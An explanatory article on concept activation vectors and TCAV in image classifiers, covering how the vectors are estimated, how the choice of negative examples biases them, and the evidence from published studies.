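# Concept activation vectors in vision models and their dependence on the examples used to build them

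## What a concept activation vector is

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that researchers use to represent a human concept, such as "striped". They compute it by contrasting the network's activations for images that show the concept with its activations for images that do not. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a procedure for using them, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). TCAV measures how consistently a concept such as stripes pushes an image classifier towards a class such as zebra.

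The older tool for this kind of question was the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a picture's classification. It covers only one picture at a time, and it shows where the evidence is but not whether colour, texture or shape mattered there.

### Activations and directions

An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the last layer gives a score for every class. The list a layer produces for an image is the image's activation at that layer. In a convolutional network, a layer outputs a grid with many channels in each cell, and Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into a single list. A 14 by 14 grid with 512 channels gives 100,352 numbers, so the activation is a point in a 100,352-dimensional space.

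The output of a single neuron sometimes tracks a recognisable concept, but a combination of neurons often does so better. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of the field, describes work in which a weighted combination of convolutional filters represented a concept better than a single filter did. A weighted combination of neurons is a direction in activation space. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

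Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (identical directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity very close to 0.

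The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Most of the evidence comes from language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version has plenty of support, but finding a direction for one feature in one model does not show that another feature, or the same feature in another model, is also a direction.

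In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined 46 vision models and ten changes of concept, such as two to three or clean to dirty. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, they matched each "two" with a similar "three" and subtracted one activation from the other. If the concept is a direction, these differences should all point roughly the same way. In 99.1% of 2,530 tests, they were more closely aligned than differences between random pairs. When the researchers checked the direction from one kind of image (digits) against another (raised fingers), only 52.2% of 13,984 tests passed. These results make it reasonable to look for a concept's direction in a vision model, but that direction may be specific to the kind of image used to find it.

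### From two sets of images to a direction

Suppose a user wants to know whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The user first collects a positive set of photographs of striped things and a negative set, typically of random photographs. Together, these sets form the probe dataset. The images need not come from the classifier's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes.

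Next the user runs every image through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer, which gives two clouds of points. A linear classifier, a small separate model, then learns to tell the clouds apart without changing the network. For an activation *a*, it computes *v · a + b*, where *v* holds one weight for each number in the activation and *b* is an offset. If the result is positive, it assigns the image to the striped side. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary between the clouds. The vector *v* is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, *v* is the CAV for "striped" at that layer.

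The original software uses a linear support vector machine by default, but logistic regression is also a common choice of linear classifier (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*).

A first check on a CAV is how well its linear classifier sorts new images. Kim and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on held-out images at each layer. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. Other papers, including *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher along the CAV than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two striped images score 5 and 2, and two images without stripes score 3 and 1. The striped image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (5 and 3, 5 and 1,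 2 and 1), so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### From the direction to a score

Good separation is evidence that the network encodes something about stripes, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information to recognise zebras, a distinction that Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) draw in *α-TCAV*. To test whether the network uses it, TCAV moves the activation of a zebra photograph a tiny step along the CAV and measures how the zebra score changes.

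Write $f_l(x)$ for the activation of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for class $k$. The concept sensitivity of the image to concept $C$ is the rate at which the score changes along the CAV $v_C^l$:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

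The right-hand side is the practical form for computation. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the zebra score rises with each number in the activation, and its dot product with the CAV adds up those rates, each weighted by the corresponding number in the CAV. A positive result means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

The TCAV score is then the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. For a class with $n$ images, $x_1$ to $x_n$, let $p_i$ be 1 if the sensitivity of image $x_i$ is above zero, and 0 if it is not. Then:

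$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

Here is the calculation for five zebra photographs in an imaginary layer with only two neurons, where the CAV is (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 | yes |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.24 + 0.16 = −0.08 | no |
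| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 | yes |
| 5 | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02 | yes |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept mostly favours the class, a score near 0 means it mostly counts against the class, and a score around 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The TCAV score counts the images with positive sensitivity but ignores how large each sensitivity is. Image 2 is fifty times as sensitive as image 5, yet each adds one to the count. Turning the CAV four degrees towards the second axis makes image 5's sensitivity negative, which lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6. The score also depends on the layer. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, point out that when the rest of the network is linear, as it is just before the class scores, a step in a fixed direction changes the class score by the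 same amount for every image. The TCAV score for a single CAV is then either 0 or 1.

Sensitivity also describes the effect of an infinitesimal step, while real changes to an image are finite. Pfau and colleagues trained a classifier of lymph-node slides on data in which the cancerous tissue had extra contrast, then changed the contrast of test slides by 3% and measured how far the predictions moved. TCAV's sensitivities did not rank the slides in the order of these measured changes (the rank correlation was −0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement). When they took a larger step along the CAV and measured the change in the output directly, the correlation was 0.85. This is only one dataset, but it is a reason to be cautious about using sensitivity, which is a gradient in one direction, to predict how the output will change for a particular image.

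### The significance test

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two sets of random photographs. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, given how much the scores vary. They halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests (a Bonferroni correction). If the average does not differ significantly from 0.5, they discard the CAV.

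Random directions score 0.5 on average because reversing a direction flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8 is as likely as 0.2. Some later work estimates this baseline instead of assuming it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean score of CAVs trained on random images.

A pass means that the score differs from what random directions would give. The bar can be low, though. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average sits about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, and a practically irrelevant concept comes out as highly significant. Pfau and colleagues tried the test on two pairings that they had picked because a connection seemed unlikely, textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons. It declared every result significant. They blame the t-test for underestimating how widely the scores of meaningless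 directions vary, and prefer a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the CAV to see what scores arise by chance. On the shark pairing, that change alone cut TCAV's rate of false positives from 100% to 60%. (Nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so "false" rests on plausibility here.)

A stricter test would not solve the larger problem, which is that no test of this kind can establish that the direction represents the concept it is labeled with. The repeated runs replace the random images but keep the same striped ones. If most of the striped images happen to show fabric, they do so in all 500 runs, and a direction that mixes stripes with fabric can easily pass.

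Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, so they knew which features defined each class. Only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and triangles, but the CAV for red still got a high TCAV score for it. The network had classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it was probably not relying on redness. More likely, the red CAV pointed partly towards triangles.

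The accuracy of the linear classifier also does not show whether the vector represents the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers for 148 concepts, replacing all the positive images with images that an ordinary classifier had mistaken for positives. These classifiers still recognised the concepts with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary ones.

### First results

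Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers of the time. Many of these experiments used relative CAVs, which contrast a concept with other named concepts instead of random photographs. Many of the results matched common sense: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others suggested bias in the networks. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had not been trained to label gender. The concept "arms" scored highest for dumbbells with only 30 pictures per concept, which agrees with earlier work in which a network's synthetic picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. The significance test was also useful because it removed CAVs for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

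These results can't be checked against a known right answer, so the paper's controlled experiment is stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to measure how much it depended on the captions. The TCAV scores, which the paper reports for cabs and cucumbers, closely matched this dependence. Fifty people who used saliency maps to judge which concept was more important were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

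The medical trial examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the signs that doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For level 1, a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also scored high, which was consistent with the model often grading level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

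### Uses, and the question of the label

The most direct use of CAVs is still testing models. For example, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies CAVs and directional derivatives to models that take both images and text. Developers can also use CAVs to correct shortcuts. They compute a CAV for a misleading feature, such as the band-aids in some photographs of skin lesions, and use it to make the model rely on that feature less. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) proposes a kind of concept bottleneck model that uses a set of CAVs to turn each activation into a list of concept strengths, from which a simple, interpretable predictor chooses the class.

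All three depend on the CAV representing what its name suggests. In their first paper, Kim and colleagues made a CAV from pictures in the category "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes by cosine similarity. The top three were pinstripes, so the CAV seemed to represent suits as well as people. Nicolson and colleagues observe that naming a CAV after its examples assumes that the name describes the vector completely and accurately. But the user chooses the name, while the direction is computed from two sets of images. This leaves open how closely the name and direction agree, and how the direction changes when someone changes one of the sets.

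## How the two sets of examples determine the direction

Researchers compute most CAVs in one of two ways. A classifier CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier, as in the original TCAV procedure. A mean-difference CAV, which needs no training, is the average activation of the positive set minus that of the negative set. The two methods usually give different directions for the same images, because the classifier's weights also depend on how the activations vary within each set.

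### The difference between two averages

Write $\bar{a}_+$ for the average activation of the positive set and $\bar{a}_-$ for that of the negative set. The mean-difference CAV is

$$v = \bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-$$

Suppose that each activation is a sum of features such as stripes, grass and sky. Feature $j$ has a fixed direction $u_j$ and a strength that varies from image to image. If $d_j$ is the average strength of feature $j$ in the positive set minus its average strength in the negative set, then

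$$v = d_1 u_1 + d_2 u_2 + d_3 u_3 + \dots$$

Each feature contributes to the direction in proportion to the difference between its average strengths in the two sets, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. A feature with the same average strength in both sets contributes nothing, however prominent it is in the pictures.

In a hypothetical layer with only two axes, the strength of stripes and the strength of grass, the true direction for "striped" is (1, 0), because moving along the first axis adds only stripes. The positive set consists mostly of zebra photographs, and zebras tend to stand on grass, so its average is (1, 0.8). The random photographs in the negative set average (0, 0.2). The mean difference is (1, 0.6). Its cosine similarity with the true direction is 1/√1.36, or 0.857, which is an angle of 31 degrees. Grass is a confound, a feature other than the concept that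 is more common in one set than in the other.

If we replace the random photographs with pictures of horses and cows in fields, which average (0, 0.8), the grass component cancels. The mean difference is then (1, 0), and the cosine similarity is 1. The network, the concept and the positive images are unchanged, so it was the matched negatives that removed the confound, which subtracting the average of the random photographs had left intact.

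Pahde and colleagues use regression to derive this vector, which they call a pattern CAV. They predict each number in the activation from the concept label (1 for positive images, 0 for negative ones) and collect the slopes. Each slope is the covariance of the label and that number, divided by the variance of the label. If a share $p$ of the images is positive, the covariance is $p(1-p)(\bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-)$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so their ratio is the difference of the averages. The regression form also makes it easy to add constraints, such as requiring most entries of the CAV to be zero.

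A third method gives the same direction as the mean difference. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) subtract the average of all the images in both sets from the average of the positive set. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show that the result is the mean difference multiplied by the negative set's share of the images. The factor is 0.5 with 50 positive and 50 negative images, and 0.75 with 50 positive and 150 negative. Scaling the CAV to length 1 removes the factor.

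Schnoor and colleagues also work out what the mean difference estimates. They treat the images as random draws from two populations, with average activations $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$. The CAV is then a random vector, with

$$\text{mean} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \text{covariance} = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of images. These formulas hold whatever the shape of the two distributions. More images reduce the scatter around the mean but leave the mean where it is, so a million zebra photographs and a million random ones would still give (1, 0.6) in the example. The negative population also has exactly as much influence on the mean as the positive one, although users tend to choose it with much less care.

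Labelling mistakes can have little effect on the direction of a mean-difference CAV. Suppose a share $q$ of the positive set consists of ordinary negative images. The average of the positive set becomes $(1-q)\bar{a}_+ + q\bar{a}_-$, and subtracting $\bar{a}_-$ leaves $(1-q)(\bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-)$, a shorter vector that points the same way. When Pahde and colleagues mislabelled a growing share of images in one experiment, the mean-difference CAV stayed close to the true direction, while classifier CAVs quickly moved away from it. The argument only works if the mislabelled images are typical negatives. If they share a feature, such as a fence that an annotator mistook for stripes, that feature enters the CAV like any other confound.

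### What a classifier adds

Among linear classifiers, linear discriminant analysis makes the effect of the two sets easiest to write down. It gives each activation $a$ a score $w \cdot a$ and finds the weights $w$ that separate the two sets' average scores as much as possible relative to the spread of scores within each set. The difference between the average scores is $w \cdot (\bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-)$. The variance of the scores within a set is $w^\top \Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-set covariance matrix. This matrix describes how much each number in the activation varies among images of the same set, and how the numbers vary together.

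Multiplying $w$ by a constant changes the gap and the spread equally, so one can fix the gap at 1 and minimise the variance. At the minimum, $\Sigma w$ has to be proportional to $\bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-$, which gives

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-)$$

The classifier CAV is therefore the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-set covariance $\Sigma$. If every number in the activation has the same variance and no two are correlated, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the two CAVs point in the same direction. Otherwise, multiplying by the inverse can change the direction and give weight to features whose averages are the same in both sets.

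In the stripes-and-grass example, let both features have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 within each set, so that images with more stripes than usual also tend to have more grass. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{4}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the grass-matched negatives, the mean difference is (1, 0) and the classifier direction is (1, −0.5). For the random negatives, the mean difference is (1, 0.6) and the classifier direction is (0.7, 0.1), or (1, 0.14) after rescaling. The values in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that the activations follow a normal distribution.

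| Negative set | CAV | Direction | Cosine similarity with the truth | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Mean difference | (1, 0.6) | 0.857 | 0.75 |
| Random | Classifier | (1, 0.14) | 0.990 | 0.76 |
| Grass-matched | Mean difference | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 |
| Grass-matched | Classifier | (1, −0.5) | 0.894 | 0.79 |

The classifier in the last row gives grass a negative weight even though the matched sets contain equal amounts of grass. Some of the variation in stripes goes along with variation in grass, so subtracting half the grass cancels part of it. This lowers the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.87 while the gap between the sets stays at 1. The negative weight therefore helps the classifier separate the sets but makes its direction worse.

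With random negatives, the same tilt away from grass helps by luck, because it offsets most of the confound. The offset would be perfect if the covariance were 0.6, the same as the gap in grass. With a covariance of −0.5, the tilt would go towards grass. The classifier's cosine similarity would then be 0.763, lower than the mean difference's 0.857, so neither estimator is always closer to the true direction.

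Small errors in a CAV's direction can greatly change its TCAV score. Suppose the score for the class "golf course" rises with grass and doesn't depend on stripes, so its gradient is (0, 1) for every image. The sensitivity to "striped" then has the same sign as the CAV's second number. Both CAVs from random negatives give a TCAV score of 1, including the one with a cosine similarity of 0.990, because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. The classifier CAV from matched negatives gives a score of 0, as if stripes always lowered the class score. Only the exact direction, (1, 0), gives the correct sensitivity of zero.

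Differences in scale between neurons also make the two estimators give different directions. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, both CAVs are (1, 1), and a change of units makes the first neuron's activations ten times larger. The mean difference becomes (10, 1), which still points from the negative images to the positive ones. The classifier now needs only a tenth of the weight on the first neuron for the same effect, so its CAV becomes (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two CAVs drops from 1 to 0.198. Pahde and colleagues prove this inverse scaling for logistic regression without a penalty. In the image classifiers VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, they found that classifier CAVs deviated more from the true direction in neurons with higher variance, while mean-difference CAVs did not.

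### Regularisation and support vector machines

Linear discriminant analysis uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, which does not exist in a real network. A layer may have 100,352 dimensions, while the probe dataset may hold 120 images. The images then do not vary in most directions, and infinitely many weight vectors separate the two sets perfectly. Practical classifiers use regularisation, which penalises long weight vectors, to select one.

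Ridge regression, which fits the concept labels with a linear function, shows the effect clearly. Once the activations are centred, its direction is

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. With a very small $\lambda$, this is linear discriminant analysis. With a very large $\lambda$, the term $\lambda I$ swamps the covariances, and the mean difference is all that remains. Schnoor and colleagues derive this limit for sets of equal size. When the penalty dominates, the ridge solution is proportional to the sum of the positive activations minus the sum of the negative ones, which is the mean difference times a constant. In their simulations, the classification error of ridge regression also approached that of the mean difference as $\lambda$ grew.

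The effect of a stronger penalty also depends on the negatives. In the stripes-and-grass example, increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 raises the cosine similarity from 0.894 to 0.970 for the matched sets but lowers it from 0.990 to 0.925 for the random negatives. At $\lambda = 4$, the values are 0.995 and 0.883. Two researchers with the same images and the same type of classifier can therefore get different CAVs if they choose different penalties, whereas the mean difference has no penalty to choose.

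A linear support vector machine places the boundary to leave the widest margin between the two sets. Only the images on the margin or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, affect the result. Schmalwasser and colleagues use an older theorem that a linear support vector machine gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis applied to the support vectors alone. In high-dimensional layers, most images are support vectors. In the seven networks they checked, 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to nearly 100% of the random images were support vectors.

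A support vector machine should therefore give roughly the mean difference if the activations vary about equally in all directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the CAVs from the two methods for 48 texture and pattern concepts, using 60 concept images and 60 random images each time. Across seven networks, the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. That is very high for a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but 0.81 still corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees, which is more than the 31 degrees by which grass turned the mean difference in the example.

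The mean difference and the support vector machine also classified new images about equally well. The mean difference was more accurate for 43.6% of the CAVs, the support vector machine for 36.9%, and they tied on the rest. Their accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases. At one layer of a vision transformer, for example, the support vector machine reached 95% and the mean difference 55%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that in such cases the averages of the two sets are close together relative to the spread of the images, so variation within the sets matters more.

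Computing the mean difference was on average 46 times faster. In a smaller comparison, full linear discriminant analysis did poorly on most networks (63% accuracy on RegNetY, against 97% for the mean difference), as one would expect with far too few images to estimate a covariance matrix. But it was the most accurate method on one of the eight networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

The choice of estimator had a modest effect on TCAV scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied both estimators to concepts that an automatic method had extracted from pictures of lionfish, zebras and police vans. For the four most important concepts of each class, the scores differed by 0.01 to 0.10. This agreement does not show that either estimator is right, because nobody knows the true importance of these concepts. Both estimators also use the same two sets of examples, so a confound in those sets can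 bias both.

### Detecting a signal and locating it

The case against reading a classifier's weights as a concept direction comes from brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) wrote *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* for scientists who trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. Their simplest counterexample has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the brain signal plus heartbeat interference, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, so its weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, even though only channel 1 contains the brain signal.

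A channel with no signal can even get a larger weight than a channel with signal. In another example, the two conditions have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between them. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, linear discriminant analysis gives weights proportional to (1, 2). These weights are the best possible for telling the conditions apart. The classifier's output correlates at 0.92 with the true condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. But the weights are a poor description of where the signal is, because the cosine similarity between (1, 2) and the true pattern, (1, 0), is only 0.447.

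Haufe and colleagues explain the discrepancy by distinguishing backward models from forward models. A backward model predicts the condition from the measurements, and its weights form a filter that has to suppress noise as well as pick up the signal. A forward model predicts the measurements from the condition, and its coefficients form a pattern that shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For linear models, multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix converts it into a pattern. In linear discriminant analysis, this cancels $\Sigma^{-1}$ and leaves the mean difference.

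Pahde and colleagues applied this argument to CAVs. It applies because TCAV moves an activation a small step along the CAV. That step amounts to adding stripes only if the vector describes how activations change when stripes appear, as a pattern does. A filter also contains components that help the classifier cancel noise, and TCAV adds those to the activation too.

A mean difference recovers the true pattern only when everything else is, on average, the same in both sets. Heartbeats, for example, cancel out if they are equally strong in both conditions of an experiment. But when the positive images are zebras and the negatives are random photographs, grass is more common in the positive set, so the mean difference also includes grass.

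### Tests against a known direction

To measure how far each kind of CAV is from the truth, one needs to know the truth. Pahde and colleagues used concepts that they could add to an image or take out of it:

- They wrote a timestamp onto 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions.
- They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a dataset of 12,611 children's X-rays, from which a network estimates the age of the bones.
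- They generated cartoon birds with FunnyBirds, a tool for making synthetic pictures, and swapped a single part, such as the beak or the wing.

For each pair of images with and without the concept, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, the true direction is the change in the activation:

$$h_i = a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)$$

The alignment of a CAV is its average cosine similarity with these changes. Separability is the AUC of the scores along the CAV.

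In VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the mean-difference CAV was better aligned than the support vector machine's CAV at every layer and on all three datasets, although the support vector machine had better separability. The same pattern appeared in six further convolutional networks and with three other linear classifiers (lasso, ridge and logistic regression). Rescaling the activations before training improved the classifier CAVs, as expected from the argument about units, but they were still worse than the mean-difference CAV.

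The researchers also looked at the neurons with the largest entries in each CAV for "timestamp". Those in the mean-difference CAV responded mainly to the timestamp, while some of those in the classifier CAV responded to unrelated parts of the picture.

These results are good evidence that classifier CAVs pick up correlated noise in real networks as well as in two-dimensional examples. They are weaker evidence that mean-difference CAVs find the right direction for ordinary concepts. The benchmark, the average of the paired changes, is itself a difference of means between two sets that are identical except for the concept. A mean-difference CAV will therefore be close to the benchmark whenever its two sets are similar in other respects, which is likely when researchers insert the concept themselves. Pasting a timestamp onto a photograph adds only the timestamp, whereas photographs of real striped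 animals often also contain hooves, manes and savannah.

Pahde and colleagues then checked whether better alignment leads to better TCAV scores. They generated ten classes of birds, each with one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts varied at random, so a network that recognised the classes had to rely on the defining parts. A CAV for a defining part should therefore produce a TCAV score far from 0.5. They report the score's distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5.

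At the last convolutional layer, the mean-difference CAVs reached the maximum in VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier CAVs reached it only in ResNet18. In VGG16, for example, the classifier CAV for a wing had the right sensitivity at the wing, but noise from the rest of the picture outweighed it and made the total negative. In ResNet18, the sensitivity was positive across the whole picture, so noise had less effect.

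The usual checks would not have caught these errors. Most of the classifier CAVs sorted unseen images with over 90% accuracy, and nearly all the TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. However, the measure in this test ignores the sign, so a TCAV score of 0 also receives the highest rating, even though it would mean that a defining part always counts against its own class.

### Removing shortcuts

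In another test, Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to repair networks that had learned to rely on an artefact. They trained the networks further with an added penalty, the square of the sensitivity along the artefact's CAV, which trains a network to ignore changes along that direction. If the CAV points the wrong way, the network can still rely on the artefact and may lose useful information.

The table gives the accuracy on test images that all contain the artefact, where a network that still relies on the shortcut does badly.

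| Network | Artefact | Uncorrected | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
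| Vision transformer | Brightness | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The mean difference has its largest advantage for VGG16 with the timestamp, where correcting with it gave nearly twice the accuracy of correcting with the best classifier CAV. According to an attribution method, the timestamp's share of the evidence behind the network's predictions fell from 62% to 26% with the mean difference, but only to 54% with the best classifier CAV. Correcting with the mean difference lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.82 to 0.80. For the brightness artefact, accuracy on clean images was 0.78 after correction with the mean difference and 0.69 with the support vector machine's CAV.

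The gains are smaller in the other networks and largely disappear in the vision transformer, where logistic regression and the mean difference are within 0.01 of each other. For brightness, logistic regression left the transformer less sensitive to the artefact (a TCAV score 0.02 from neutral, measured along the true direction, compared with 0.06 for the mean difference). The paper does not explain this. One possible reason is that the researchers corrected the transformer at a fully connected layer and the other three networks at convolutional layers, where a CAV has separate entries for every position in the picture and so can pick up more noise.

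The results are also less clear for a real artefact, the band-aids in some ISIC2019 photographs. For VGG16, accuracy on images with band-aids rose from 0.75 to 0.79 with the mean difference and to 0.78 with the support vector machine. For the other three networks, the choice of CAV changed this accuracy by at most 0.01. Pahde and colleagues say the scores are similar because the band-aids had little effect on ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 to begin with.

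An earlier version of the paper reports an exception that fits the theory well. When Pahde and colleagues corrected ResNet18 for brightness, accuracy on the brightened images was 0.74 with logistic regression and 0.67 with the mean difference. They suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with the artefact's direction. The mean difference would include such signals if their averages differed between the two sets, and the penalty would then train the network to ignore them too.

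Pahde and colleagues expect classifier CAVs to work better than the mean difference for detecting whether an image contains a concept, which is consistent with their higher separability. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, for example, use a predictor that works from concept scores. The predictor can compensate for some error in the directions, but it needs scores that separate the images well.

### When no single direction separates the sets

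Both estimators assume that the positive images lie mostly to one side of the negative ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training a network to separate classes does not require it to arrange concepts this way. Suppose that tigers cluster around the point (1, 1) in activation space, zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A linear final layer can classify all four animals, because a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. But no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the unstriped ones (lions and cows). With equal numbers of each animal, the striped and unstriped images both average (0, 0), so the mean-difference CAV is zero.

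A concept activation region replaces the direction with an area that can have any shape and several parts. Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector machine that classifies an activation by its closeness to the positive and negative examples, so the tigers and the zebras can each have their own part of the region. They replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. They tested this on 112 visual attributes of birds, such as wing colour, with 200 positive and 200 negative images for each. The regions identified the attributes in new images more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers. Region scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual share of each species' images that show the attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. This comparison somewhat disadvantages TCAV, because its scores are meant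 to measure whether a concept affects the class score, not how often it occurs in the class. Region scores involve no gradient, so a high score for yellow wings shows that the network represents most images of a species as having yellow wings, but not that it uses them to recognise the species.

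## Choosing the images without the concept

A CAV describes how the positive images differ from the negative ones, so using a different kind of negative image changes what the CAV represents. Users have far more freedom in choosing negatives than positives, because the positives for a concept such as stripes must show stripes, while almost any image without stripes can be a negative.

The stripes-and-grass example shows how much this matters if the layer has two more axes, one for dots and one for properties that photographs share, such as smooth shading. The striped images average 1 for stripes, 0 for dots, 0.8 for grass and 1 for photographic properties. Each row of the table gives the mean-difference CAV obtained by subtracting the average of a different negative set from the striped average. The true stripes direction is (1, 0, 0, 0). The averages are invented, so only the pattern matters.

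| Negative set | Its average | CAV | Cosine similarity with the truth | Question that the CAV answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (0, 0, 0.2, 1) | (1, 0, 0.6, 0) | 0.857 | How do these images differ from photographs in general? |
| Images from the same collection, labelled "not striped" | (0, 0, 0.6, 1) | (1, 0, 0.2, 0) | 0.981 | How do images with and without the label differ in this collection? |
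| Dotted things | (0, 1, 0.2, 1) | (1, −1, 0.6, 0) | 0.651 | Is an image more striped or more dotted? |
| Ten other concepts, one of them "dotted" | (0, 0.1, 0.2, 1) | (1, −0.1, 0.6, 0) | 0.854 | What sets stripes apart from the rest of the list? |
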